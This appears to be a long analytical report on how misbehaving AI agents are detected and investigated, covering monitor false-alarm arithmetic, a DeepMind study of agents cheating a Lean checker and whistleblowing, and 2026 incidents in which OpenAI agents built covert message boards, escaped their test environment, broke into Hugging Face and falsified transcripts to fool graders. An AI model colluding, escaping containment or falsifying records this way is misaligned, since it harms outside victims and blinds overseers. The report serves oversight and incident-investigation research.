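If the two monitors make independent mistakes, a person has 109 cases to check, which takes about nine hours. However, the operator has to run the second, slower monitor about 10,000 times a day and misses one more bad case in ten. The agent may also have acted before the second monitor finishes its check. If the operator holds back every flagged action until then, about 10,000 innocent interactions will be delayed.

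The improvement depends heavily on the monitors making different mistakes. Two language models that read the same transcript will probably misread some of the same innocent conversations, so a different kind of evidence, such as a reply from the organiser of the supposedly cancelled meeting, is more useful.

Each independent signal that flags a case multiplies the odds that the case is bad by the signal's recall divided by its false positive rate. The first monitor multiplies the odds by 99 and the second by 90, raising them from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 11. A third signal as good as the second would raise them to about 8 to 1. But requiring all three signals would cut overall recall to about 80%, so the combined check would miss two of the ten bad cases.

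Checking only risky interactions gives the best results in the table for the least work, but only because the example assumes that the operator knows where to look. Such checks would catch a false cancellation but miss five separate questions about a professor's week.

### Agents that report other agents

Other agents might supply some of the missing evidence, because they are present when the misbehaviour happens. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study that shows the promise and limits of this approach. A hundred agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They had a public message board, private messages, a shared library of accepted proofs and a channel for reporting problems. Their instructions forbade cheating.

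One agent found that it could redefine mathematical symbols inside its submission, turning a hard problem into a trivial one that the checker accepted. Other agents learned the trick from the library and private messages over about 27 minutes. The agents had solved 37 problems correctly before the discovery and used the trick to claim the remaining 34.

Fourteen percent of the agents cheated, including 5% that had first followed the rules. A larger share, 24%, became whistleblowers, although nobody had told them to report cheating. The remaining 62% never noticed the cheating. One whistleblower tested the trick, confirmed that false proofs could pass, warned the other agents and filed a bug report. A report like this avoids much of the base-rate problem because a person can quickly check whether the trick works.

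OpenAI set agents separate tasks in a hacking test, but about 1,200 of them found one another on an improvised message board and about 700 joined the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a search of the transcripts for agents that considered alerting humans. An automated classifier found ten possible cases, three to six of which were real. None of those agents alerted anyone.

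The investigators relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts, so they may have missed some cases, but they are unlikely to have missed anything like the proportion of whistleblowers in the DeepMind study. Many of the attackers wrote that the attack was outside their task, so their silence wasn't due to ignorance. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

METR reports three explanations from one of its AI analysts. Some agents thought reporting wasn't their job, some saw no way to do it, and some treated the message board as the proper authority. One agent that found a private key in the logs called for urgent containment, but posted the call on the board.

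Incentives probably mattered too. In the DeepMind study, an accepted proof closed the problem to everyone else, so agents that cheated took problems away from honest ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly hoped to learn how their test was scored, and many of them had been given impossible tasks. They stood to gain from one another's cheating. The two groups also ran on different models, so we can't tell from these two cases which difference mattered most.

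A reporting channel would remove one of the obstacles METR describes, but somebody has to act on the reports. In the DeepMind study, nobody monitored the channel in real time, and the whistleblowers could not remove a false proof or reopen a problem.

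## How the known cases came to light

Outside the laboratory, the people affected have mostly been the first to notice misbehaving agents. In five of the seven cases in the table, all from 2026, the victims noticed something wrong before the organisation running the agents told them.

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed, and how | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent attacks a software maintainer in a blog post | February | The victim, from a link the agent posted | The victim, in February |
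| Anthropic's models break into outside systems during tests | From April | Anthropic, which knew of three cases by 30 July and a fourth by 10 September | Anthropic, in July and September |
| OpenAI's agents edit Wikimedia sites and flood them with requests | Around May | The victim, by investigating its own sites | The victim, on 5 October |
| OpenAI's agents use a German wiki as a message board | 24 May to 2 July | Moderators in June, OpenAI apparently on 21 June, and outside researchers in late August from the edit history | The researchers, on 4 September |
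| OpenAI's agents get out of their test environment | From 26 May | An OpenAI team that saw it happening in late May, then a security alert on 27 June | OpenAI, in August |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | The victim by 16 July, and OpenAI on 20 July after an alert about other activity | The victim on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
| Agents probe the website of Epoch AI | From 20 October | The victim's staff, from unusual traffic | The victim, after the event |

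A live alarm played a part only in the two cases that began inside OpenAI's own test systems. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's first three cases came from misconfigured tests going back to April, so the earliest may have stayed out of public view for about three months. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) covered the fourth. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). Spain's data protection agency is investigating a breach in which an agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and reached personal data (Townsend, 2026, *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*).

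Most of these cases involve unauthorised access by agents run by a single developer. None shows agents of different principals lying to each other, or an agent working out where somebody will be. The closest thing to deception across a trust boundary is impersonation, which occurred on the German wiki and at Epoch AI. OpenAI's agents account for four of the seven cases, partly because of where people looked. The Wikimedia Foundation, for example, concentrated its investigation on OpenAI's agents.

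### What victims could see

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, noticed almost at once when AI agents began searching its live website for administrators' credentials and restricted records on 20 October. A company called Trajectory Labs had told about 40 agents to obtain the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist, and never to give up. Epoch's staff opened a hotline through which the agents could write to them. In three hours the agents sent 36,411 requests and 487 messages, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026).

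In some of the messages, the sender claimed to be an Epoch employee, and in others, an engineer or auditor who needed the data. Epoch's staff were well placed to doubt these claims because they know who works there.

Trajectory Labs told Epoch about the experiment the next day, as Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reported, and the two agreed to continue on a copy of the site. Some agents kept looking for the real site, and Trajectory Labs suspended the tests on 2 November. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports three separate events in October and says that the agents reached no private data. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not verified this. Tom's Hardware notes that Gemini had also targeted companies in earlier security tests. Epoch found the behaviour within hours but relied on Trajectory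 Labs to learn who was behind it and why.

Wikimedia took months to discover that rogue agents had been active on its sites. Its data query service had a partial outage in May, but the foundation checked for rogue agents only after they were reported elsewhere. It found millions of automated requests and a number of unapproved edits, almost all in test areas that ordinary readers don't see. A few edits changed the settings of a citation tool, probably so that the agents could use it to fetch data from other sites. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) reports that Wikimedia found no sign of coordination between agents on its systems and no evidence that they had compromised its data.

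Wikimedia says only that the traffic may have contributed to the outage. OpenAI thanked Wikimedia for its "detailed findings" and said the two were analysing the activity together, according to Khaleej Times' *Wikipedia operator says OpenAI rogue agents made 'potentially malicious' edits* (2026). A day later, OpenAI said it had not yet found confirmation of a link to the outage, according to Kommersant's *OpenAI не подтвердила причастность к атаке ИИ-агентов на Wikimedia* (2026). A website's owner can see that a service has failed and which addresses sent it traffic, but the agents' developer has the records of what they were doing. Wikimedia complained about the effort it had to spend investigating and attributing the activity.

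### The message board on a German wiki

Outsiders have reconstructed the wiki case in more detail than any other, because the agents left almost all their messages in public. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki on 4 September. It describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents, about 17,000 of them on DSEwiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years.

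The agents were doing timed research on the web, and each usually had to answer five related questions. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, waited about 43 minutes, and then had 65 seconds for a follow-up question it had not seen. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so an agent that learned its next question from another agent could work on it during the wait. The agents were supposed only to read the internet, but they found a way to write to it.

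On 11 May the agents tried to edit a different public wiki, and on 24 May they managed to write to DSEwiki, where they at first posted lists of useful links. On 16 June they began to message one another in large numbers. Over the next seven days they made about 13,000 edits, asking for answers, pooling results and discussing how to get around their restrictions. On 20 June one agent posted a way past OpenAI's network controls, and 14 minutes later another claimed to have used it successfully.

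By then the site's moderators were deleting the agents' pages. On 19 June an agent noticed that they were deleting pages in alphabetical order, so it made a backup page with a name starting with ZZZ. Other agents posed as moderators. The real moderators had thus seen the posts about two months before the researchers did, but they could delete the pages without finding out who was writing them.

Von Arx and Byrd found the posts in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agent activity, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, reports that the researchers had asked the OpenAI model Sol where it would look for message boards if it went rogue, and then followed the patterns it suggested. They rebuilt deleted pages from DSEwiki's edit history, which keeps every edit longer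 than 64 characters. Another site kept only edits longer than 100 characters, so a few pages are lost.

### How the researchers traced the agents to OpenAI

Many of the agents used names such as OpenAIResearcher, but anybody can choose such a name, so the researchers looked for better evidence. Of the edits on DSEwiki, 98.5% came from addresses on Azure, the Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI uses along with others. The tool that ChatGPT uses to fetch web pages usually sent a read request for the edited page within minutes of the edit. collusion.wiki counts 380,901 requests from that tool in June alone.

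An OpenAI customer could still have been running the agents on Azure, but the researchers thought this unlikely. The agents used more than 3,700 names over six weeks, which suggests the operation would have been expensive for anyone outside an AI company. OpenAI's safeguards for customers would also probably have blocked some of what the agents tried.

The strongest evidence was a series of visits to the wiki. On 21 June, people using addresses registered to OpenAI's headquarters began to read the agents' pages. The agents, which had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days, stopped the next day and returned only on 1 and 2 July. The researchers count 13 headquarters addresses and attribute 42 more to employees because those visitors behaved similarly. They conclude that OpenAI's staff found the message board and probably shut the agents down. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that the agents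 were its own but did not say when it had learned of them.

### What the posts could not show

The researchers had the agents' messages but not their chains of thought, which stayed inside OpenAI. For example, they could see an agent posing as a moderator, but not whether it had considered that this was against the rules. They also could not tell why particular agents joined in, or whether the work was part of training or a test. The number of agents is uncertain too, because the agents chose their own names and one agent could have used several.

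When OpenAI investigated the separate group of agents that attacked Hugging Face, it reviewed the reasoning from past training runs, according to its technical report of August 2026. It found that agents had occasionally left notes in shared systems, that other agents had found the notes and begun to collaborate, and that training had then reinforced the habit. The wiki agents may have learned to use message boards in the same way, but nobody could establish that from their posts alone. The researchers believe that the two groups were distinct, and say that the wiki agents' chains of thought would probably reveal much more about their motives and strategy.

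### Why the wiki case stayed private

OpenAI's technical report on Hugging Face came out nine days before the researchers' findings and did not mention the wiki. The independent review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, covered only 7 to 13 July, so it would not have included the wiki either. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes a Reuters report in which unnamed OpenAI employees said they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

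OpenAI also said that the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack and did not belong in a report about it. That is a reasonable explanation for leaving it out of the technical report, but less so for leaving it out of the company's answer to two congressmen. They had asked after the attack whether OpenAI knew of similar cases, and its reply of 31 August did not mention the wiki. Mowshowitz considers that reply part of a cover-up.

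In its statement, OpenAI called the wiki incident a case of misalignment similar to others it had disclosed, and argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such events. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to publish a disclosure framework within weeks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, points out that the European code OpenAI had signed sets reporting deadlines, but not for this kind of event. The European Commission nevertheless confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the wiki from OpenAI, but did not say when.

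### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had also seen trouble in its own systems well before the attack. Its test environment included a package server, which supplied agents with software without giving them direct access to the internet. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server for other agents. More notes followed and the server became a message board, separate from the one on the wiki. By 26 May agents were using it to help one another reach the internet.

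| Warning at OpenAI | Time before the break-in of 11 July | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May, a team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | More than six weeks | In early July, the leaders responsible for incidents were still unaware of the board |
| On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity, which staff traced to a hacking test and its message board | Two weeks | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
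| On 5 July, after the server had failed, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it | Six days | OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |

*Dates and responses from OpenAI's technical report.*

On 8 July, agents reached the internet again and built a new message board on the rebuilt server. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer.

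OpenAI discovered its connection to the Hugging Face intrusion while investigating an attack on its own infrastructure. On 19 July a monitoring tool detected unusual activity by the agents carrying out that attack, and staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after an intrusion into its systems and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its records. The two companies compared their evidence and concluded on 20 July that they were probably investigating the same attack.

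OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. By the end of the month, it had disclosed that the agents had also accessed four other services (Abdullahi, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*). In September, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site as early as May.

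Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI that its systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that it had let the tests continue both times. This is accurate for June, but in July OpenAI interrupted the work and repaired the server. It treated the problem as a security flaw in one system and restarted the tests within two days, without dealing with the agents' habit of looking for a way to talk to one another. The agents that built the new board had been trained while the old one was in use.

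Von Arx doubts that the attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident. Nobody can test that, but the dates make it plausible that better communication within the company would have helped. OpenAI staff were apparently reading the wiki on 26 June, one day before the on-call team decided that a hacking test with its own message board could continue. Anyone who knew about both the wiki and the message board would have had good reason to see a pattern.

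### Undetectable or unmonitored?

OpenAI claims that if its current chain-of-thought monitoring had been running at the time, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Until then, the company had focused such monitoring on agents that wrote code for its staff, rather than on research runs like these. The agents made little attempt to hide their intentions in their reasoning, and wrote very explicitly about trying to deceive the automated graders. Their attempts to tamper with records did not affect the logs that monitors read.

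Küsters gives the main reason for doubt in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. He argues that, because of the base-rate problem, recognising misbehaviour in one transcript afterwards is very different from raising a useful alarm among millions of transcripts as they are produced. He points out that the first useful signs at OpenAI came from infrastructure data, not from the agents' reasoning. Küsters was writing before OpenAI published its claim, but his objection still applies to it.

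A large group of misbehaving agents is easier to catch than a single one, because more of the monitor's alarms are real. If the roughly 1,200 agents on the July message board accounted for 1,200 of a million transcripts in one day, and a monitor caught 99% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, about one alarm in nine would be real. With only ten bad transcripts in a million, the figure would be one in a thousand. Many of the real alarms would also involve the same test and the same server, so staff who could see all the agents' transcripts could confirm one case and quickly find others.

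But the same monitor would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive a page are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. That can work only if pages are rare. OpenAI reserves round-the-clock pages for the most severe alerts, which should help, but it does not give a false positive rate with its claim. It also expanded the monitoring after the attack, when it already knew what to look for, so catching that attack in hindsight is weaker evidence than catching a new one would be.

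The task was even harder because the agents were taking a hacking test, where a monitor that flags hacking would also go off during honest runs. OpenAI reports that another of its safeguards, in which a second model reviews risky actions before an agent takes them, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. To be useful in such a test, however, a monitor has to distinguish attacks on the assigned target from attacks on anything else. This may be partly why the on-call staff let the test continue in June, since unusual network activity can look like a hacking test working as intended.

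The June alert shows that the response was a problem as well as detection. A tool flagged the activity two weeks before the attack, and people correctly traced it to its source. An extra alert one day before the attack would have helped only if they had responded to it differently. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The rule to pause when in doubt addresses this failure more directly than a better monitor would.

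On this evidence, the attack on Hugging Face was detectable, and OpenAI failed partly because it was not monitoring the agents' reasoning and partly because it did not act on what its other tools had found. The agents' activity in the wiki case also appears to have been detectable, since they wrote on public pages for weeks and outsiders found the posts once they looked. Monitoring agents' reasoning may work less well on newer models. According to Nolan, OpenAI's tests of its model Astra found that the chain of thought can reveal substantially less about misbehaviour than before.

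These cases don't measure how much other misbehaviour goes undetected, because the table includes only cases that somebody noticed. The agents in the table sent thousands of requests, brought down a server, filled a wiki or told the victim what they had done. An agent that only sends one false message about a meeting, or asks one question about a professor's plans for Monday, could more easily go unnoticed.

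## How investigators get from raw logs to findings

When OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it was still working out what the agents had done and why. On 29 July 2026 it agreed to let three outsiders examine the records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. In their report, published on 26 August, they are unusually open about how they reached their conclusions and where they might be wrong.

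The agreement set seven questions for the investigators to answer: which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how far they collaborated, and whether the hacking test itself contributed to their behaviour. The investigators were due to spend two days in OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits, because the first two left them unsure how much of the evidence they had seen.

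### From 20 million entries to 70,000 messages

The agents had built their message board in the cache of OpenAI's package server, writing messages as directory names. OpenAI copied that part of the cache on 20 July and found about 20 million files and directories. The agents started their messages with "zz" because the tool they used to read the cache listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so these appeared first. About 1.2 million entries began that way. With help from an OpenAI researcher, the investigators also examined the other 18.8 million. Those did not seem to be deliberate communication, although most related to cheating on hacking tasks.

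Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments. A directory name can hold only a short text, so the agents cut files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The investigators looked for numbered sequences, reassembled the pieces and tried to decode them. They identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages this way. They think the leftover entries hold a few thousand more messages and a few hundred more files, which would bring the total for files and messages to over 70,000. They decoded 4,489 of the files but opened far fewer.

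These messages show only what the agents told each other, so the investigators needed an agent's transcript to learn what it had done before posting and what it was thinking.

### Did the transcripts cover the attack?

OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for terms related to known steps of the break-in. Such a search tends to find agents that did what the searchers already know about. To see how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI analyst look for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the analyst identified the writers of only three. OpenAI then repeated the test on a larger sample that included about 300 messages clearly about the attack, and could trace only 25% of those to the 285 transcripts.

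For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied all 1,196 hacking-test transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address. This set partly overlapped with the earlier one, and together they contained about 1,300 transcripts.

The investigators repeated the test with 100 messages from those dates. This time the analyst found the exact action that produced each of 93 messages. It linked six more to an agent but not to an action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or because a reset of the agent's container (the closed environment it ran in) had wiped part of the record. It could not link the last one to any agent. METR concludes that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of it.

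A sample of 100 doesn't quite support "well over 95%", because finding 99 authors out of 100 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true share as low as 94.6%. For the 93 exact matches, the range is about 86% to 97%. The test also gives the most weight to the agents that wrote the most, so it provides little evidence about an agent that read the board for hours and posted twice. The search for the board's address should have caught such agents, but tracing messages can't confirm that it did.

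The test also does not cover messages that agents exchanged elsewhere, either through other parts of the package server or in files passed through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on the server. The estimate fits what the investigators saw, but they did not check it carefully.

### Rebuilding the clock

The transcripts recorded roughly when each run started and ended, but not when the agent took each action. OpenAI said it could not recover those times within the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date. They then assumed that the steps in between were evenly spaced. If an agent saw the time t₁ at step k₁ and the time t₂ at step k₂, the estimate for a step k between them is

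time at step k = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (k − k₁) / (k₂ − k₁)

If an agent saw the time 14:00 at step 200 and 14:10 at step 300, investigators can estimate that it reached step 250 at about 14:05. The estimate will be wrong if one of the steps in between was a command that ran for eight minutes.

To test the method, the investigators hid known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But known times tend to come in clusters, so most trials had another known time close by. The worst estimate, in a stretch with few known times, was wrong by about nine hours.

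OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. For the ten that happened when the agent had seen the clock, the times in the transcripts were accurate to within seconds. For the other ten, which fell between clock readings, the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. Because only ten estimates were checked, up to about a quarter of all such estimates could still be off by more than that, at 95% confidence.

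A difference of a few minutes can matter when investigators are working out which agent copied another. Several agents set up personal mailboxes on the message board, and at least two seem to have had the idea independently. The investigators could show that another agent copied the idea, without relying on exact times, because its transcript showed it inspecting someone else's mailbox and deciding to adopt the convention. One apparent case of tampering seemed to have happened before the message board existed. The investigators now think that the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was far off, or the agent had not tampered with anything.

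### Machines that read for the investigators

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Even if each transcript were only one million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours per transcript, or more than 30 working years for all of them. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading. They estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided free.

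They ran twelve sweeps over the whole collection, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or deleting messages. In each sweep the model read every transcript piece by piece, listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI analyst then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote a summary. The people read the summaries and checked selected passages against the original text.

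Sweeps like these work from a description of the behaviour rather than a list of keywords, so they can find an agent that puts its plan in unexpected words. Docent, a tool the research lab Transluce released in 2025, works similarly. A user describes a behaviour in ordinary language, and a model searches a collection of transcripts for it and groups the results. A developer can also search old records for misconduct that raised no alarm when it happened. Anthropic reviewed its evaluation transcripts from July 2026 onwards and found that its agents had tried to get into government websites, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*.

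The analysts made many mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early sweep for deception missed all the falsified tool calls, which the investigators discovered only on their third visit. The analysts also produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators had no time to read much of what three of the twelve sweeps had found.

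Any errors in a sweep carry over into the numbers it produces. A model counted about 700 agents in the attack, using a particular description of what counted as taking part. Changing such a description can change the result a great deal. Under a narrow reading of the question, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

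GPT-5.6 Sol was also a poor choice of analyst. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository with a harmless-looking description, but the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents had approved the change.

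The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. It would have been useful to have another developer's model check at least the most important passages. But METR is surely right that nobody could have done the work in six days without AI. It thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, and it is less sure of these findings than of those about simpler incidents that people can investigate by hand.

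### Records that the agents had falsified

The transcripts were not fully reliable. Some agents had worked out how to make the record show one command while the system ran another, or to alter the output a command appeared to return. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the collection, contain falsified tool calls. The real number is probably higher, because the sweep missed some cases the investigators knew about from other evidence.

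All the cases the investigators found were small trials and easy to recognise. In one, an agent told the system to print the word "REAL", but the recorded output was a different word. An agent also had to prepare the falsification with actions that were visible in its transcript. The investigators looked for subtler cases and for agents that had used the technique on a large scale, and found neither. They argue that the gap between these crude trials and tampering that leaves no trace is wide, so they would have expected to see some attempts in between.

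That argument makes undetected falsification unlikely, but it depends on the same transcripts and the same AI readers. The board is a partly independent source. An agent that had learned to erase its past would probably have told the others, since agents shared most of their discoveries. The investigators saw no such message, though they say they did not search thoroughly. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had also gained enough control over the server to edit its contents. The investigators think it unlikely that any agent changed the copy in a way that matters, because they saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and because the agents had little reason to alter the record.

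The agents falsified records to fool the scoring program, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts, but they showed little sign of trying to hide anything from people. This was lucky for the investigators, because agents that expected an investigation would have had a reason to falsify the records that investigators use.

### Who set the terms

OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from their report. It let them publish at most 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning. Their private version had more than 100, so they paraphrased the rest. They were allowed to say in general terms where OpenAI had made cuts and whether the missing information was important to their conclusions. They report that it was not, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

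The terms did not allow the investigators to examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the server and erased the earlier message board. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

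Critics have argued that the investigation was not independent. OpenAI chose the period and the questions, could edit the result, and can decide whether to invite anyone next time. Some want AI companies to give investigators the access and editorial freedom that air accident investigators have, and the law to require this after serious incidents.

The investigators took no payment apart from the computing credit. But METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, and the published report includes findings that embarrass OpenAI, such as how many agents took part and how rarely ethical doubts stopped them. The narrow scope seems a bigger problem than the redactions, because readers can allow for a number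 they know is missing, but nobody outside OpenAI can say what the transcripts from June contain.

The terms of reviews also differ, as two of METR's reviews of an Anthropic risk report show. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic cut nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared extensive further data and could redact only non-public information. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

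### Which agent, and which step

Once investigators know what happened, they usually want to know which agent was responsible. Researchers call this task failure attribution. The Who&When benchmark, which Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, made it measurable. It contains logs of failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents, in which people have marked the agent and step that caused each failure.

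The benchmark defines the cause by asking what would have happened otherwise. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ(i,t) be the run that follows if agent i does the right thing at step t instead of what it did. The step is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause by convention. Suppose one agent misreads a calendar at step 3, a second agent passes the mistake on at step 5, and a third deletes the professor's appointment at step 9 without checking. Correcting any of the three steps would have saved the appointment, so step 3 counts as the cause. But someone who wants to prevent the next failure might care more about the agent that deletes appointments without checking.

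Language models did badly at finding these steps. The best method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, while the best method for identifying the step was right in only 14.2%. Models were better at identifying the agent when given the whole log at once, and better at identifying the step when they went through the log one step at a time.

Later methods do better by considering how a run would have gone if a step had been different. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) has a model guess the hidden cause of a failure, propose a correction and predict whether the run would then have succeeded. On Who&When, it identified the step that caused the failure in about 47% of runs from automatically built systems and 29% from hand-built ones. *AgenTracer* (2025) created more training examples by correcting steps in failed runs and planting errors in successful ones, then used them to train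 a small model that outperformed much larger ones. Newer models may do better, but even at 47% accuracy, an investigator who accepted the model's answer would blame the wrong step more often than not.

The agents in these benchmarks were also trying to succeed together and had no reason to hide their mistakes. The definition assumes that a single correction could have saved the run, which is doubtful for the attack on Hugging Face. One agent started the message board and later asked the others to look for Hugging Face credentials. Another found the credentials and then a weakness in Hugging Face's systems, and a third gained much deeper access. If the first agent had never posted, the rest would probably have found another way to communicate, since other agents had set up a different board about five hours earlier. When several agents are ready to take the same step, correcting any one of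 them doesn't prevent the failure, so the failure may have no cause under the benchmark's definition.

Tracing influence is more useful in such cases. The investigators matched agents' messages with the agents that had read and acted on them. An agent that called itself PHASEONE followed by a number took over the research of the board's founder and handed out hundreds of assignments, which other agents often divided up and passed on. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. This makes it a leading organiser of the efforts to cheat, although not one of the main coordinators of the attack itself.

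Through the tracing, the investigators also learned that "PHASEONE" was an agent's name. Until their third visit, they had taken it for a stage of some collective project. They had also been unsure whether each name on the board belonged to one agent. With nearly complete transcripts, they could confirm that it usually did, apart from some cases of mistaken identity.

### Replaying a run with one thing changed

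Investigators can test a claim about what caused an agent's action by replaying the run. They restore everything the agent had seen up to a chosen step, change one element, let the agent continue, and compare the result with unchanged replays. They need many replays of both kinds because a language model's output is partly random, so the agent may act differently each time.

Suppose Professor Alvarez's agent deleted an appointment after another agent wrote that it was cancelled. In 50 unchanged replays, the agent deletes the appointment 40 times. In 50 replays without the message, it does so three times, so the message was clearly a major cause. If the agent had still deleted the appointment 38 times without the message, investigators would have to look for another cause, perhaps an instruction to fit the student in no matter what. They would not learn from either result whether the sender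 had lied.

Replaying a run is harder when other agents are involved. Investigators can play back the other agents' recorded replies, but once the run takes a different course, those replies may no longer fit the agent's messages. They can instead run all the agents again, which is more realistic, but small random differences build up, so investigators need many more replays to see an effect. Playing back recorded replies is better for finding out why one agent took its next step, while rerunning all the agents is better for finding out what the group would have done.

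The investigators at OpenAI could do neither, because most of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model that they had no access to, which OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model". They had to rely on comparisons over time. For example, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. The timing strongly suggests that this discovery drew the others in, and many agents wrote that it was why they were joining.

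Their answer to the seventh question, whether the hacking test contributed to the behaviour, has a similar basis. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken into in the way the instructions require. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, which led them to the package server and, through it, to one another. This explanation is convincing, and the agents' reasoning supports it. Running the same agents on only solvable tasks would show how much of the behaviour remained.

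### What agents write about their reasons

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a July 2026 post in which METR set out what such an investigation should establish. METR wanted to know the facts of the incident, what "motives" had driven the agents, and how training and deployment had produced those motives. The word "motive" needs some care when applied to a language model, but an investigator can treat it as a pattern in what the agent does. For example, an agent might keep looking for a way into the scoring program when one route is closed, then stop once the program is out of reach.

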